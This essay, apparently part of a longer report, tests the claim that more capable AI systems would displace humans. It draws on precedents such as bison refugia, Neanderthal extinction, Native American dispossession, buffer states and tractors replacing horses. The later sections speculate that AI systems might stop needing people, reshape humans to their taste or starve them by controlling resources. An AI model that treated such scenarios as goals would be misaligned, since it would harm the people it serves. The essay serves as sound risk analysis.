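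The European bison is Europe's largest land mammal, and its best-known wild herd lives in the Białowieża Forest in Poland. According to Undark's *In a Forest in Poland, a Battle Over Beetles, Bark, and Bison*, Kerley and Kowalczyk argued that the bison is built to graze on open grassland. Hoofed animals that live in forests tend to be smaller and to eat leaves and twigs. In their account, centuries of hunting and then the First World War trapped the bison in the forest.

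The forms of carbon and nitrogen in an animal's bones reflect what it ate, so they can be used to test the refugee argument. *European Bison as a Refugee Species?* (Bocherens, Hofman-Kamińska and colleagues, 2015) examined bones from shortly after the last ice age, and Undark reports that the results supported the argument. But in the paper's version of the hypothesis, bison were under pressure both from people and from forest replacing open steppe as the climate warmed. The spread of forest alone might have removed much of their grassland.

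*Refugee species* (2012), a reply from researchers who had mapped the bison's historical range, disputes the early role of humans, reporting no evidence that people determined where bison lived before 8,000 years ago. More recent tracking suggests that bison are adaptable. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *New insights from European bison ecology* describes a study with the largest bison dataset so far, in which the animals used whatever habitat was available. They used cropland as a food source even where that meant tolerating more people. Bison evidently don't need forest, though they may not be as badly off in it as the word "refugee" suggests.

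The law also helped decide where the bison survived. In the mid-sixteenth century a Polish king made poaching bison punishable by death. Later rulers kept strict protections in Białowieża, according to The Nature Conservancy's *The Remarkable Story of How the Bison Returned to Europe* (2017). Guards protected the bison in the forest, though it may have been poor habitat. When protection failed in the twentieth century, the species soon died out in the wild. By the 1920s only 54 bison were left, all in captivity, and today's herds descend from 12 animals.

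### Driven there, or killed everywhere else?

Suppose that a species of deer has 1,000 members on a fertile plain and another 100 in the poorer hills above it. If hunters kill every deer on the plain and none in the hills, the species will survive only on poor land, even though no deer moved there. A biologist who arrives later and finds the 100 deer may wrongly conclude that something drove them uphill.

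All the range studies share this survivorship problem. A map of where a species remains doesn't show whether the animals retreated there, escaped being killed because the place was remote, or were protected, like the Białowieża bison. Researchers need other evidence to tell, such as dated bones from the better land or an experiment that returns animals to that land to see whether they thrive. The Australian removals also provide such evidence.

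Survivorship bias also makes marginal habitats look safer than they are. Britnell and colleagues measured marginalisation only in species that had lost some but not all of their range, because an extinct species has no present habitat to measure. Species that died out because they had no hills to retreat to are therefore missing from the comparison. The studies can show that survivors often live in poor conditions, but not how often a species under pressure survives.

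A small refuge does not necessarily protect the survivors from hunters either. Hunters usually give up on a rare species because finding the last few animals costs too much. But research led by Matthew Burgess, summarised by UC Santa Cruz, found that hunting can stay profitable at very low numbers if a shrinking range packs the survivors close together. Examples include tigers, Asian elephants and bluefin tuna.

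### The great apes

Gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans are the closest living case of the danger described in the argument, because they are intelligent animals whose nearest relatives became much more capable. All of them are endangered. Like people, they enjoy fruit, but competition for food has played little part in their decline.

Hunting and disease have killed apes even where the forest remained. In 2003 Peter Walsh and colleagues estimated that ape numbers in Gabon had fallen by more than half between 1983 and 2000, though most of the country was still forested. They blamed commercial hunting, which logging roads made easier, and the Ebola virus. In 2006 Magdalena Bermejo and colleagues estimated that Ebola had killed about 5,000 gorillas in and around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo.

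Forest clearance matters more in Borneo, though killing is important there too. Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the island had lost about 148,500 orangutans in sixteen years. Numbers fell fastest where people had cut down the forest or turned it into plantations. But far more orangutans disappeared from forest that was still standing, some of it selectively logged, which suggests that people were killing them.

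In each case humans won because they had guns, roads, chainsaws and greater numbers, which they owe to their intelligence and ability to cooperate. The apes lost because people hunted them for meat and took their habitat for timber and land, not because people were better at finding food such as figs.

Mountain gorillas show how a group can come to depend on another. They live on steep, cold slopes surrounded by farms in central Africa. Around 1980 there were about 250 in the Virunga volcanoes, the larger of their two homes. By 2016 there were just over 600, after decades in which rangers guarded them, vets treated them and tourists paid to see them. They recovered, without any growth in their habitat, because people stopped killing them and began looking after them, and they still depend on this continuing.

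### Neanderthals

Neanderthals resembled modern humans far more than any ape does. They hunted the same large animals in the same places, so if competition for food ever eliminated a close relative of ours, it was most likely the Neanderthals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Researchers have used three different models to try to explain why.

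In 2008 the archaeologist William Banks and colleagues published *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*. They matched dated Neanderthal and modern human sites to simulated climates, then used software designed for predicting animal ranges to map where each group could have lived during a mild period, a severe cold spell and the mild period after it. The land suitable for Neanderthals did not shrink enough to explain their disappearance, yet they occupied less and less of it while modern humans spread. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition was responsible.

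That conclusion depends heavily on the dates. In 2014 Thomas Higham and colleagues redated sites across Europe and put the end of the Neanderthals at about 40,000 years ago, which would leave few or none alive in the last of the three periods. The model also can't show whether modern humans took the Neanderthals' game, killed them or brought disease, since any of these would leave suitable land empty.

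Climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading, competing and interbreeding across Eurasia. His 2020 paper reports that abrupt climate change alone did not produce a realistic extinction. Neanderthals died out at about the right time only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. This shows that competition could have caused the extinction and roughly how large the advantage would have to be. But Timmermann chose that advantage himself, so the simulation cannot show that modern humans had it.

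In a 2019 study, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, with no modern humans present. Inbreeding alone eliminated only the smallest populations. When they added the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population and chance variation in births and deaths, populations of every size they tried could die out. So Neanderthals might have died out because there were so few of them, even if they were the equals of modern humans in every way.

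If Neanderthals died out by chance alone, the timing was a remarkable coincidence, because they had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, often in small numbers, and then vanished soon after modern humans came. Competition and chance could also have acted together. If newcomers took some of the best hunting grounds, the remaining Neanderthal groups would have been smaller and further apart, and inbreeding or a few bad winters could have wiped them out. Competition would then have been the underlying cause, although the last Neanderthals may have had plenty to eat. Some Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans, and most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA.

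### How often was competition the cause?

Among these cases, competition for the same food is a plausible main cause only for the Neanderthals, and a partial cause for Australia's marsupial predators. Moravec's example supports his argument least. Killing was a major cause for the apes and probably for the bison, and land use was the main cause for the mammals that Britnell and colleagues studied.

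A wider count gives a similar result. In 2016 Sean Maxwell and colleagues reviewed the recorded threats to 8,688 species listed as threatened or near threatened. Hunting, fishing, logging and other harvesting affected 72 per cent of them, and farming affected 62 per cent, with many species facing both. The count covers living species, so it doesn't show what caused past extinctions. It also wouldn't reliably include slow losses to a natural competitor, which are hard to see.

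How much this weakens the displacement claim depends on what counts as competition. Ecologists usually mean competition between species that live in similar ways, and in that sense the animal record gives the claim little support. But a farmer who ploughs up a grassland also takes it from the bison, even though he doesn't live like them or eat what they eat. This is the sense of resource competition that matters for AI, and it requires only that the farmer have a more profitable use for the land and the power to take it.

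Land conversion is therefore a better precedent for Moravec's worry than his marsupials are. It has affected hundreds of mammal species within a few thousand years, and most of them survive, in smaller numbers and often in worse habitat. The killing of apes is a precedent for direct attack rather than for competition over resources. People hunted apes for meat, which an AI system would not need from humans, though it might have other reasons to attack them.

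## What happened to weaker human societies among competing powers?

Most weaker societies lost land or independence, and many lost both, though a good number survived as peoples. They were weaker in arms, numbers, organisation or resistance to disease, not in intelligence. Smallpox, for example, killed enormous numbers of Native Americans because they had no immunity to it.

These cases therefore can't show what a large gap in intelligence does to the weaker side, but they can show what strong groups do with other people's land once they can take it, and whether having several strong groups around helps the weak. The comparison with AI is still loose. Two human societies need almost exactly the same things to live, so their niches may overlap more than those of people and machines. But conquerors and conquered could also talk, trade, marry and pray together, which sometimes saved lives.

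### What Native Americans lost

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) uses treaties, court records and tribes' own archives to compare where each tribe in the contiguous United States once lived with the land it has today. Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7 million square kilometres and now have formally recognised land on about 427,000, a loss of 94 per cent. Many places were home to more than one tribe, and counting such land once for each of them gives a loss of 98.9 per cent. Of the tribes in the records, 42 per cent have no recognised land, and the rest have on average 2.6 per cent of their former area.

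The method probably exaggerates the loss somewhat, because Farrell and colleagues counted the whole of any county where a tribe had territory in the past but used exact boundaries for the present. The old records also omit some land and sometimes whole tribes, which understates the loss. Neither problem seems large enough to change the general result.

The tribes' remaining land gets nearly two more days a year above 100 degrees Fahrenheit (about 38 Celsius) and about 23 per cent less rain than the land they had before, and it is 19 per cent less likely to lie over oil and gas. But it is also lower and flatter, which usually makes farming easier, so the findings on farmland are mixed.

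Governments often moved tribes to land that settlers did not want, and some of that land later became valuable. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of Dakota to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In the 1870s the Osage bought a rocky reservation in what is now Oklahoma, partly because they expected settlers to leave it alone. The land turned out to have oil underneath, and the Osage became rich because they had kept the mineral rights. The government then put many of them under white guardians, some of whom stole from them, and in the 1920s some of their neighbours murdered Osage people to inherit their shares of the oil income.

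### Did farmers push foragers onto poor land?

Anthropologists long assumed that the hunter-gatherers of recent centuries lived in marginal habitats because farmers had taken the good ones. In 2007 Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe tested this with satellite data on how much new plant matter grows in a place each year. *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?* (Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 36 foraging societies in Porter and Marlowe's sample averaged 600 grams of carbon per square metre and the 150 other societies averaged 737, a difference that was not statistically significant. Porter and Marlowe attributed the difference mainly to foragers in the far north, where nobody could farm anyway, in a prepublication passage quoted in Very Remote Period Indeed's *Living on edge* (2006). In warm climates the foragers' land was slightly more productive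 than the farmers', though again not significantly.

With so few foraging societies, and so much variation among them, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Cunningham and colleagues repeated it with more years of data and larger areas around each society, and again found no significant difference in productivity between foragers' and farmers' land. Herders had the least productive land. The !Kung of the Kalahari, a common textbook example of foragers in a harsh place, were unusual. Their land was about a third as productive as the model predicted for foragers at that latitude.

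Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, got the opposite result with a slightly different definition of foragers. The earlier studies counted societies as foragers if they depended on farming for less than 10 per cent of their living. Medupe and colleagues raised that limit to 16 per cent and found that foragers did live on less productive land. Because the result reverses with so small a change in definition, it is weak evidence either way. Medupe and colleagues also doubt that plant growth is a fair test at all, since a rainforest produces a great deal of wood and leaves that people can't eat.

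Survivorship is also a problem here, as it is for maps of shrunken animal ranges. Cunningham and colleagues point out that rich river valleys such as those of the Nile, the Ganges and the Mississippi are under-represented in the sample because other societies had taken them over long before. Foragers who once lived there and disappeared can't lower the average. So the studies suggest that the surviving foragers were not especially badly off, but farmers may still have taken a great deal from the others. Farrell and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing the same peoples before and after.

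According to Archaeology Magazine's *How Hunter-Gatherers Persisted in Northwestern Europe's Wetlands* (2026), people descended from Anatolian farmers spread across Europe between 6500 and 4000 BC and mixed with local hunter-gatherers, and ancient DNA shows that 70 to 100 per cent of the population's ancestry changed. Few foragers seem to have joined the farmers. Penn State's *Ancient DNA reveals farming spread through migration, locals slow adopt it* describes a study that found most kept foraging while farming gradually displaced their way of life. But in the wetlands, river valleys and coasts of north-western Europe, hunter-gatherer populations lasted another 3,000 years, presumably because there was plenty to catch and little dry ground to plough.

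Medupe and colleagues found a similar pattern worldwide. Intensive farming was rare in very wet places, and in Africa it was less common where there were many tsetse flies, which carry diseases that kill cattle. Foragers and small-scale gardeners could carry on in some of these places because intensive farmers couldn't use them. Many such areas of Africa now have intensive farming, thanks to boreholes and campaigns to eradicate the flies. As in the ecological models, the weaker side had a refuge only while the stronger side couldn't use the area.

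### The Haudenosaunee between two empires

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations, or six after the Tuscarora joined in 1722. They lived in what is now upstate New York, between French Canada and the English colonies. After decades of damaging war with the French, they made peace at Montreal in 1701 and promised to stay neutral in future wars between France and England. That summer they also renewed their friendship with the English at Albany.

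For most of the next sixty years both empires courted them. Their warriors could raid either side's frontier and obstruct its trade, and might do so if the other side made a better offer. Officials therefore gave them guns, gunpowder and cloth, and had a reason to restrain colonists who wanted their land. This worked because two empires were competing for their friendship and they had enough fighters to help or harm either one.

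In 1759, when Britain was winning its war with France, Haudenosaunee warriors helped it capture the French fort at Niagara. France formally gave up Canada in 1763. By then the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back gifts to Native nations and restricted their supply of gunpowder, since he no longer had to worry that they would side with the French. Several nations went to war over this and other grievances, joined by many of the Seneca, who were part of the Haudenosaunee. The war helped persuade London to forbid settlement west of the Appalachians, but settlers crossed the line anyway, and a treaty moved the line farther west in 1768.

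The American Revolution put the Haudenosaunee between two rival powers again, and neither would let them stay neutral for long. Most of them fought for Britain, while most of the Oneida and Tuscarora fought for the Americans. American troops burned about forty Haudenosaunee towns in 1779. Four years later Britain handed the region to the United States in a treaty that did not mention its Native allies. Although most of the Oneida had fought on the winning side, they lost nearly all their land to New York over the following decades. Removals were still going on in 1846, when a third of the Cayuga had to leave New York for Kansas (Farrell et al.).

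Rivalry between Europeans was also disastrous for some of the Haudenosaunee's neighbours. In 1649 Haudenosaunee warriors with guns from Dutch traders broke up the Wendat (Huron) confederacy, which traded with the French. When strong powers compete for weaker allies, they may arm one weak group against another.

### How Siam stayed independent

Siam, now Thailand, was the only country in South-East Asia that Europeans never colonised. Britain took Burma and Malaya on one side, and France took Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos on the other. Siam made large concessions to stay independent. A treaty with Britain in 1855 limited its import duties to 3 per cent and exempted British subjects from its courts. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam surrendered its claims east of the Mekong. It ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain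 in 1909.

Central Siam survived in large part because Britain and France wanted a buffer between them. In 1896 they signed an agreement, to which Siam was not a party, that neither would send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya, Bangkok's river, without the other's consent. Siam's kings also did much to protect the country. They built a central administration and a modern army, and hired advisers from several European countries to avoid depending on one. They had also opened Siam to foreign merchants, which left Britain with less to gain by conquering it.

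### Are states between rivals safer?

Siam and the Haudenosaunee are memorable because they held out, so their survival doesn't show how often rivalry protects the weak. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) studied why states cease to exist using event history analysis, a method for estimating how a condition, such as having powerful neighbours, changes the chance of an event over time. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Fazal argues that each rival fears the other will seize the buffer and grow stronger. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so both have a reason to seize it first.

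Poland shows how this can end even without a war between the rivals. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, and each took a share so that the others wouldn't gain on it. Siam's neighbours could have done the same, and to some extent they did at the edges. (Game theorists have models of when the strong will divide the weak and when they will guard them.)

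One objection is that territorial disputes, rather than a buffer state's location, might cause its death. Quarrels over land could both turn neighbours into rivals and lead to the invasion of the country between them. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, revisited Fazal's result and considered territorial as well as geographical routes to state death. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) considers the same objection, which is hard to settle because both buffer status and territorial disagreements are difficult to measure.

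Fazal also found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This counts against a simple version of the displacement claim, in which the weakest should go first. Many weak states survived because no strong one had enough reason to take them. A population can also survive its state's "death", which Valeriano and Van Benthuysen define as formally losing control over foreign policy. There was no Polish state for 123 years, but there were still millions of Poles, and they got their state back in 1918.

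The Haudenosaunee were worse off once the French were defeated. The colonists wanted Haudenosaunee land for farms, with or without an enemy, and fear of the French had been one of the few things holding them back. A power that takes a buffer state to keep it out of enemy hands, by contrast, has less reason to do so once the enemy has gone. Moravec's argument is about competitors who want resources for their own use, so the Haudenosaunee are a closer precedent than the buffer states.

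### The decline of conquest

Since 1945 the violent death of states has almost stopped. Fazal's later book, *State Death*, attributes this largely to a norm against conquest that the United States has promoted and enforced. Nuclear weapons and the growth of trade probably contributed too, and their effects are hard to separate. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. This is the clearest case of enforcement, though Kuwait's oil gave the coalition other reasons to act.

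The norm against conquest protects whole countries better than parts of them. The political scientist Dan Altman showed in 2020 that attempts to conquer entire states had become rare, while seizures of small areas continued. Russia tried to take much more than a small area when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other states responded by arming Ukraine, but the norm hadn't deterred a great power that was willing to accept the consequences. Fazal had warned that the norm could erode.

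### Why conquerors kept people alive

Around 1230 some Mongol nobles proposed clearing the farmers out of northern China to make pasture for horses. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the Mongol ruler Ögedei, replied that taxes on those farmers would bring in half a million ounces of silver a year, as well as silk and grain. Ögedei let him try, and the money came in. The story comes from Yelü's official biography, which probably flatters him, but the reasoning is plausible. The Mongols could have used the land for pasture, but they left the farmers on it because taxing them paid better.

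Conquerors also had a reason to keep people alive when they needed their labour. From the 1570s the Spanish drafted about a seventh of the adult men in much of the Andes each year, in rotation, to work for the silver mines at Potosí. The work killed many of them, but the Spanish needed their villages to survive because next year's workers would come from there. In eastern North America, settlers mostly wanted the land without its inhabitants. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in 2006 that this explains why settlers treated Native Americans and enslaved Africans so differently, since having more slaves made owners richer but having more Native Americans left settlers less land to farm. Where Europeans wanted furs instead of farmland, they needed Native hunters and had much less reason to remove them.

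Religion and law gave the conquered some protection as well. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the peoples of the Americas were capable of becoming Christians and must not lose their liberty or property. Spain's New Laws of 1542 restricted what colonists could demand of them. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy sent to enforce these laws, and the crown withdrew some of the most important provisions. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The federal government did little to uphold the ruling, and in 1838 its soldiers began forcing the Cherokee west, a removal in which about 4,000 people may have died.

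### When the powerful have no use for people

If conquerors spared people mainly for their work and taxes, those reasons would lapse if machines came to do the work better and more cheaply. Something close to this happened in the Scottish Highlands. Around 1800, landlords were making large profits from kelp, seaweed that their tenants gathered and burned to make an ingredient for soap and glass. To keep their workers, they supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After 1815, cheaper substitutes ruined the kelp trade. Landlords then evicted many tenants to make room for sheep, and some landlords paid for tenants' passage to Canada. The tenants were no less able or deserving than before, and many belonged to the same clans as their landlords.

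But some people without economic value to the powerful have kept their land, or regained some security on it. Parliament gave the remaining Highland tenants secure tenure in 1886, after rent strikes and soon after many of them had gained the vote. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, where a small group of foragers pay no taxes, sell nothing and shoot arrows at visitors. Protecting them requires very little of India, so their case is a weak test of whether a state would protect such people if it had to give up much more to do so.

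The British campaign against the Atlantic slave trade was far more expensive. In 1999 the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that it cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, while foreign sugar producers gained. Britain remained the leading naval and commercial power throughout, which is direct evidence against the idea that a competitor who pays for other people's welfare must fall behind. But Britain was far ahead of its rivals, and the same expense might have been harder to sustain if they had been closer.

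Brazil's protection of the Yanomami is a harder test because their land contains gold that others want. In 1992 the government reserved about 96,000 square kilometres of the Amazon for them, an area larger than Portugal. By the early 2020s some 20,000 illegal miners were working there, bringing malaria and poisoning rivers with mercury. In 2023 a new government declared a health emergency and sent in police and soldiers to remove the miners. The Yanomami were of no economic use to that government, but they were citizens with a constitutional right to the land, and they had Brazilian and foreign supporters who thought they should keep it.

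## Which species do well alongside humans, and why?

The species that do well alongside humans are mostly the ones people feed. Our World in Data puts livestock at 59 per cent of the total weight of the world's mammals and humans at 36 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for all wild mammals, including whales. People keep this vast number of dependants even though they compete with each other, often fiercely. This bears on the no-dependants claim, which holds that AI systems in competition could not spare the resources to keep dependants. How encouraging it is for humans depends on why people keep the animals.

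### How much the world's mammals weigh

In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated the weight of every major group of living things. They counted only carbon, so that differences in water content wouldn't distort the comparison. Livestock came to about 100 million tonnes of carbon, humans to 60 million and wild mammals to 7 million. Domestic poultry outweighed wild birds by nearly three to one.

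Farmers report their livestock, but nobody has counted most wild species. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) found population estimates for 392 land mammal species, about 6 per cent of the total. Together, these 392 species weigh 12 million tonnes. The researchers used them to train a statistical model that predicts a species' population density from its body weight, range size, diet and extinction risk. With this model, they estimated that another 4,413 species weigh about 10 million tonnes. That brings the total to 22 million tonnes, with a plausible range of 13 million to 38 million.

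| Mammals | Live weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Cattle alone | 420 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 22 |
| Dogs | 20 |
| Cats | 2 |

Luca Santini and other critics used local population densities instead and estimated a total of 55 million tonnes for just 158 wild land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues replied that about 85 per cent of this weight came from ten species, and that the method gives far larger populations than specialists accept (*Reply to Santini et al*, 2024). Even 55 million tonnes would be less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

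The imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a later study by the same team, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where the team works, wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while the total weight of people has risen about eightfold and that of domesticated animals about fivefold. The nineteenth-century figures rest on limited data.

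Bar-On and his co-authors estimate that the total mass of mammals is now about four times what it was before humans helped wipe out many of the largest species. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the estimate of the earlier mass is much less certain than many readers have assumed. If that estimate is roughly right, a dominant species can greatly increase what the land supports, but the species it has no use for can still lose most of what they had.

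### Useful, liked, hard to remove or protected

People keep cattle for meat, milk and leather, and the world's herd has grown from about 940 million in 1961 to more than 1.5 billion. People also keep honeybees, which make honey and pollinate crops. In 2009 Marcelo Aizen and Lawrence Harder reported that the number of managed hives worldwide had risen by about 45 per cent in half a century. In the United States, however, the number of managed colonies fell from about 5.9 million in 1947 to fewer than 2.5 million by 2005.

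Some dogs and cats work, but most owners in rich countries keep them for company. The American Veterinary Medical Association estimates that the number of pet dogs in the United States rose from 52.9 million in 1996 to 89.7 million in 2024. Affection for dogs in general doesn't protect every dog. Common estimates suggest that American shelters killed more than ten million dogs and cats a year in the early 1970s, though they now kill well under a million.

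Rats live alongside people without being useful or popular. In 2025 Jonathan Richardson and colleagues studied inspections and reported sightings in 16 cities and found that rats were increasing in 11. But the Canadian province of Alberta has stayed almost free of rats since the 1950s, with patrols along its border, and conservationists cleared rats from the island of South Georgia by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters, for about £10 million. So rats survive in most places because getting rid of them costs more than people will pay, and a cheaper method could change that.

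Taking away pigeons' food can reduce their numbers more effectively than killing them. The Swiss city of Basel killed pigeons for decades with little lasting effect, because the survivors bred and replaced the losses. Around 1990 the city persuaded residents to stop feeding them, and within about four years the flocks had shrunk by half.

Some of the most successful wild mammals are also pests. The white-tailed deer makes up more of the total weight of wild land mammals than any other species, and its North American population has recovered over the past century to about 45 million. Deer have probably benefited because people removed many of the wolves that ate them. Greenspoon and colleagues note that people regularly cull deer and wild boar in some places.

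Law protects species that people might otherwise hunt or crowd out. In the south-west Atlantic, whalers reduced humpback whales from about 27,000 to about 450 by the 1950s. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the population had recovered to about 25,000. Countries agreed to protect humpbacks in the 1960s, two decades before the general moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. By then whales were scarce and vegetable oils had replaced most whale oil, so most countries gave up little by stopping. Norway and Japan still wanted the meat, and they hunt some other whale species today. Mountain gorillas needed guards and vets as well as a ban to recover.

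### What happened to working horses

Horses are the best-documented case of a species losing its usefulness to a machine. The first machines increased the demand for them. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses had to haul them to and from the stations, and the number of horses in the United States grew along with the railways during the nineteenth century.

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, close to the all-time peak, according to the government report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). *Show Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper item, dates the start of the decline in horses to 1915, when farms had 21.4 million, while mules kept increasing until 1925. Farmers used about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland to feed these animals, so anyone who could do without them had a lot of land to gain.

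The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to census figures cited by Southeast AgNet (2026), and by then they outnumbered horses and mules. Tractors did more work in a day and cost less to run. In a 1943 study from the South cited by Csorba, a tractor cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules.

The decline sped up as tractors improved. The number of horses and mules fell by 44 per cent in the twenty years to 1940, by 46 per cent in the next ten and by 57 per cent in the eight after that, to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. They lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, where wages were low and farmers often couldn't afford tractors. In 1956, about two thirds of the American farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days.

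Much of the fall happened because farmers bred fewer replacements, without anyone killing a healthy animal. Mules were especially vulnerable because they are the offspring of a donkey and a horse and almost never reproduce. According to HistoryNet, a herd left to itself lasts only as long as its longest-lived member.

Many of the other animals were no longer needed and went to slaughter. In 1952, the peak year, federally inspected plants turned more than 357,000 horses and mules into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. Csorba's yearly figures for 1948 to 1958 add up to about 2.7 million, which equals roughly 40 per cent of the fall in horse and mule numbers over that time. These animals made up a smaller share of all deaths, because foals born in those years replaced some of the horses and mules that died.

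Horse numbers fell until the 1950s, then recovered because more Americans had the money and free time to ride for pleasure. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, put the total at about ten million. The American Horse Council counted 7.2 million in 2017 (EquiManagement, *Trends in the Equine Industry*), but the two surveys used different methods, so the lower figure may not reflect a real decline. In a more recent international survey of almost 28,000 people involved with horses, two thirds called their horse a partner or family member and 1 per cent called it a work animal (EquiManagement, *Business Briefs*).

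On the most generous count, the recovery brought back fewer than half of the animals lost since 1920, while the number of Americans nearly tripled. It also mostly favoured different breeds. In 1954 breeders registered only 85 new Percherons, once the country's most popular draught breed. Farm horses could not have turned themselves into riding horses, and the species survived because people had another reason to want it.

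### Would mutual benefit last?

Some AI optimists argue that very unequal parties often settle into arrangements that benefit both. People could harm bees far more than bees could harm people, but a farmer who understands pollination wants more bees. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young. The wolves mostly leave the young alone and hunt rodents, which they catch more often when the monkeys are around. The optimists add that greater ability makes it easier both to cooperate with a weaker party and to destroy it, so it doesn't by itself make destruction more likely.

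Communication could extend such arrangements. In 2023 the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that people don't trade with ants, which could clean narrow pipes or look for leaks, mainly because we can't tell them what we want or agree on what to give them in return. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to trade between them.

Horses also understood instructions, but tractors still replaced them. A party that can build a cheaper substitute no longer needs its partner, however well the two cooperated before, and can stop paying for its upkeep without ever attacking it. Greater ability therefore makes replacement more likely when it makes substitutes cheaper. Some almond growers now plant self-fertilising trees, which reduces the number of beehives they rent. Cattle could also be replaced if factories learned to grow meat from cells at a low enough price. *Uncoupling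 Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites an estimate that this could free up to 99 per cent of the land now used for meat production. The estimate is optimistic and the industry barely exists, but the figure shows how much people might gain by no longer keeping cattle.

The Southern farmers who kept their mules knew about tractors but couldn't justify the expense. Similarly, people might stay useful to AI systems for a long time in jobs where a robot costs more than a person, even if AI systems could build the robot. Mules kept that advantage only until tractors became more versatile and larger farms absorbed the small ones.

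People ignore most species, such as plankton, and optimists also suggest that AI systems might ignore people. But people can ignore plankton because they have no use for the open ocean, where most of it lives. The same indifference harms rainforest animals when farmers want their land. Humans, like those animals, live on land that has many other uses.

### Numbers, welfare and freedom

Broiler chickens, which farmers raise for meat, are among the most successful birds in history if success is measured only by numbers. The world slaughters more than 70 billion chickens a year. Most broilers live for about six weeks in crowded sheds. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one weighed 4.2. Such fast growth is hard on the legs. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed how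 well 51,000 British broilers walked at about 40 days old, and more than a quarter walked badly.

A species can therefore do well in numbers but badly in welfare (how good its members' lives are) or freedom (how much they control where they live and what they do). The ratings below are rough, especially for welfare.

| Group | Numbers | Welfare | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | Enormous | Poor | Almost none |
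| Pet dogs in rich countries | High and rising | Often good | Little, since owners control food, movement and breeding |
| Riding horses | Well below the working peak | Varies with the owner | Little |
| City rats | High | Hard to judge, but many die by poison | Considerable |
| Humpback whales | Recovering | Much like that of other wild animals | Nearly complete |
| Mountain gorillas | Low but rising | Fairly good, with help from vets | Considerable, within a small guarded area |

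Dogs do well as long as their owners treat them well. Humpback whales have more freedom and mostly just need people to leave them alone. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably but couldn't decide anything important would be a serious loss for humans, even though the population wouldn't have fallen.

### Which of these conditions could humans meet?

People are useful to AI systems now because they build and repair the data centres and power stations. They would remain useful until machines could do this work at a lower cost, counting the cost of keeping people alive. After that, AI systems could still protect humans if they cared about humans for their own sake, but the AI systems would decide which human traits they liked. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding the ones that suited them, and an AI system that was fond of humans might prefer a tamer kind of human.

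Humans would be poorly suited to surviving alongside a stronger party the way rats survive alongside humans. A brown rat can breed at about three months, while people take well over a decade to mature and usually have one child at a time. People also depend on farms, water supplies and power lines, so a stronger party could starve them without hunting them, much as Basel shrank its pigeon flocks by limiting their food. But unlike rats, people can plan sabotage or threaten to shut down a power station, which can make removing them difficult, at least while AI systems depend on equipment that people can reach.

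Humans' greatest advantage over animals is in law. Whales had to wait for another species to defend them, whereas people already own property, write laws and command police forces. People can set terms for AI systems before those systems become stronger. These terms would keep protecting people only if someone able to enforce them still wanted to.

A species is safer with several kinds of protection than with one. People still kept horses for riding after farm work disappeared, while mules, which people valued mostly for work, had fewer other uses. It also helps if a species can find food and reproduce without people. The wild horses of the American West, descended from escaped and abandoned animals, survived this way after people stopped needing them. Hunters still caught many of them for pet food until Congress protected them in 1971. That year there were about 25,000 wild horses and donkeys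 on federal land, and by 2025 there were about 73,000. The government removes thousands in a typical year, partly because they eat grass that ranchers want for cattle.

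## Would AI systems need the resources that humans live on?

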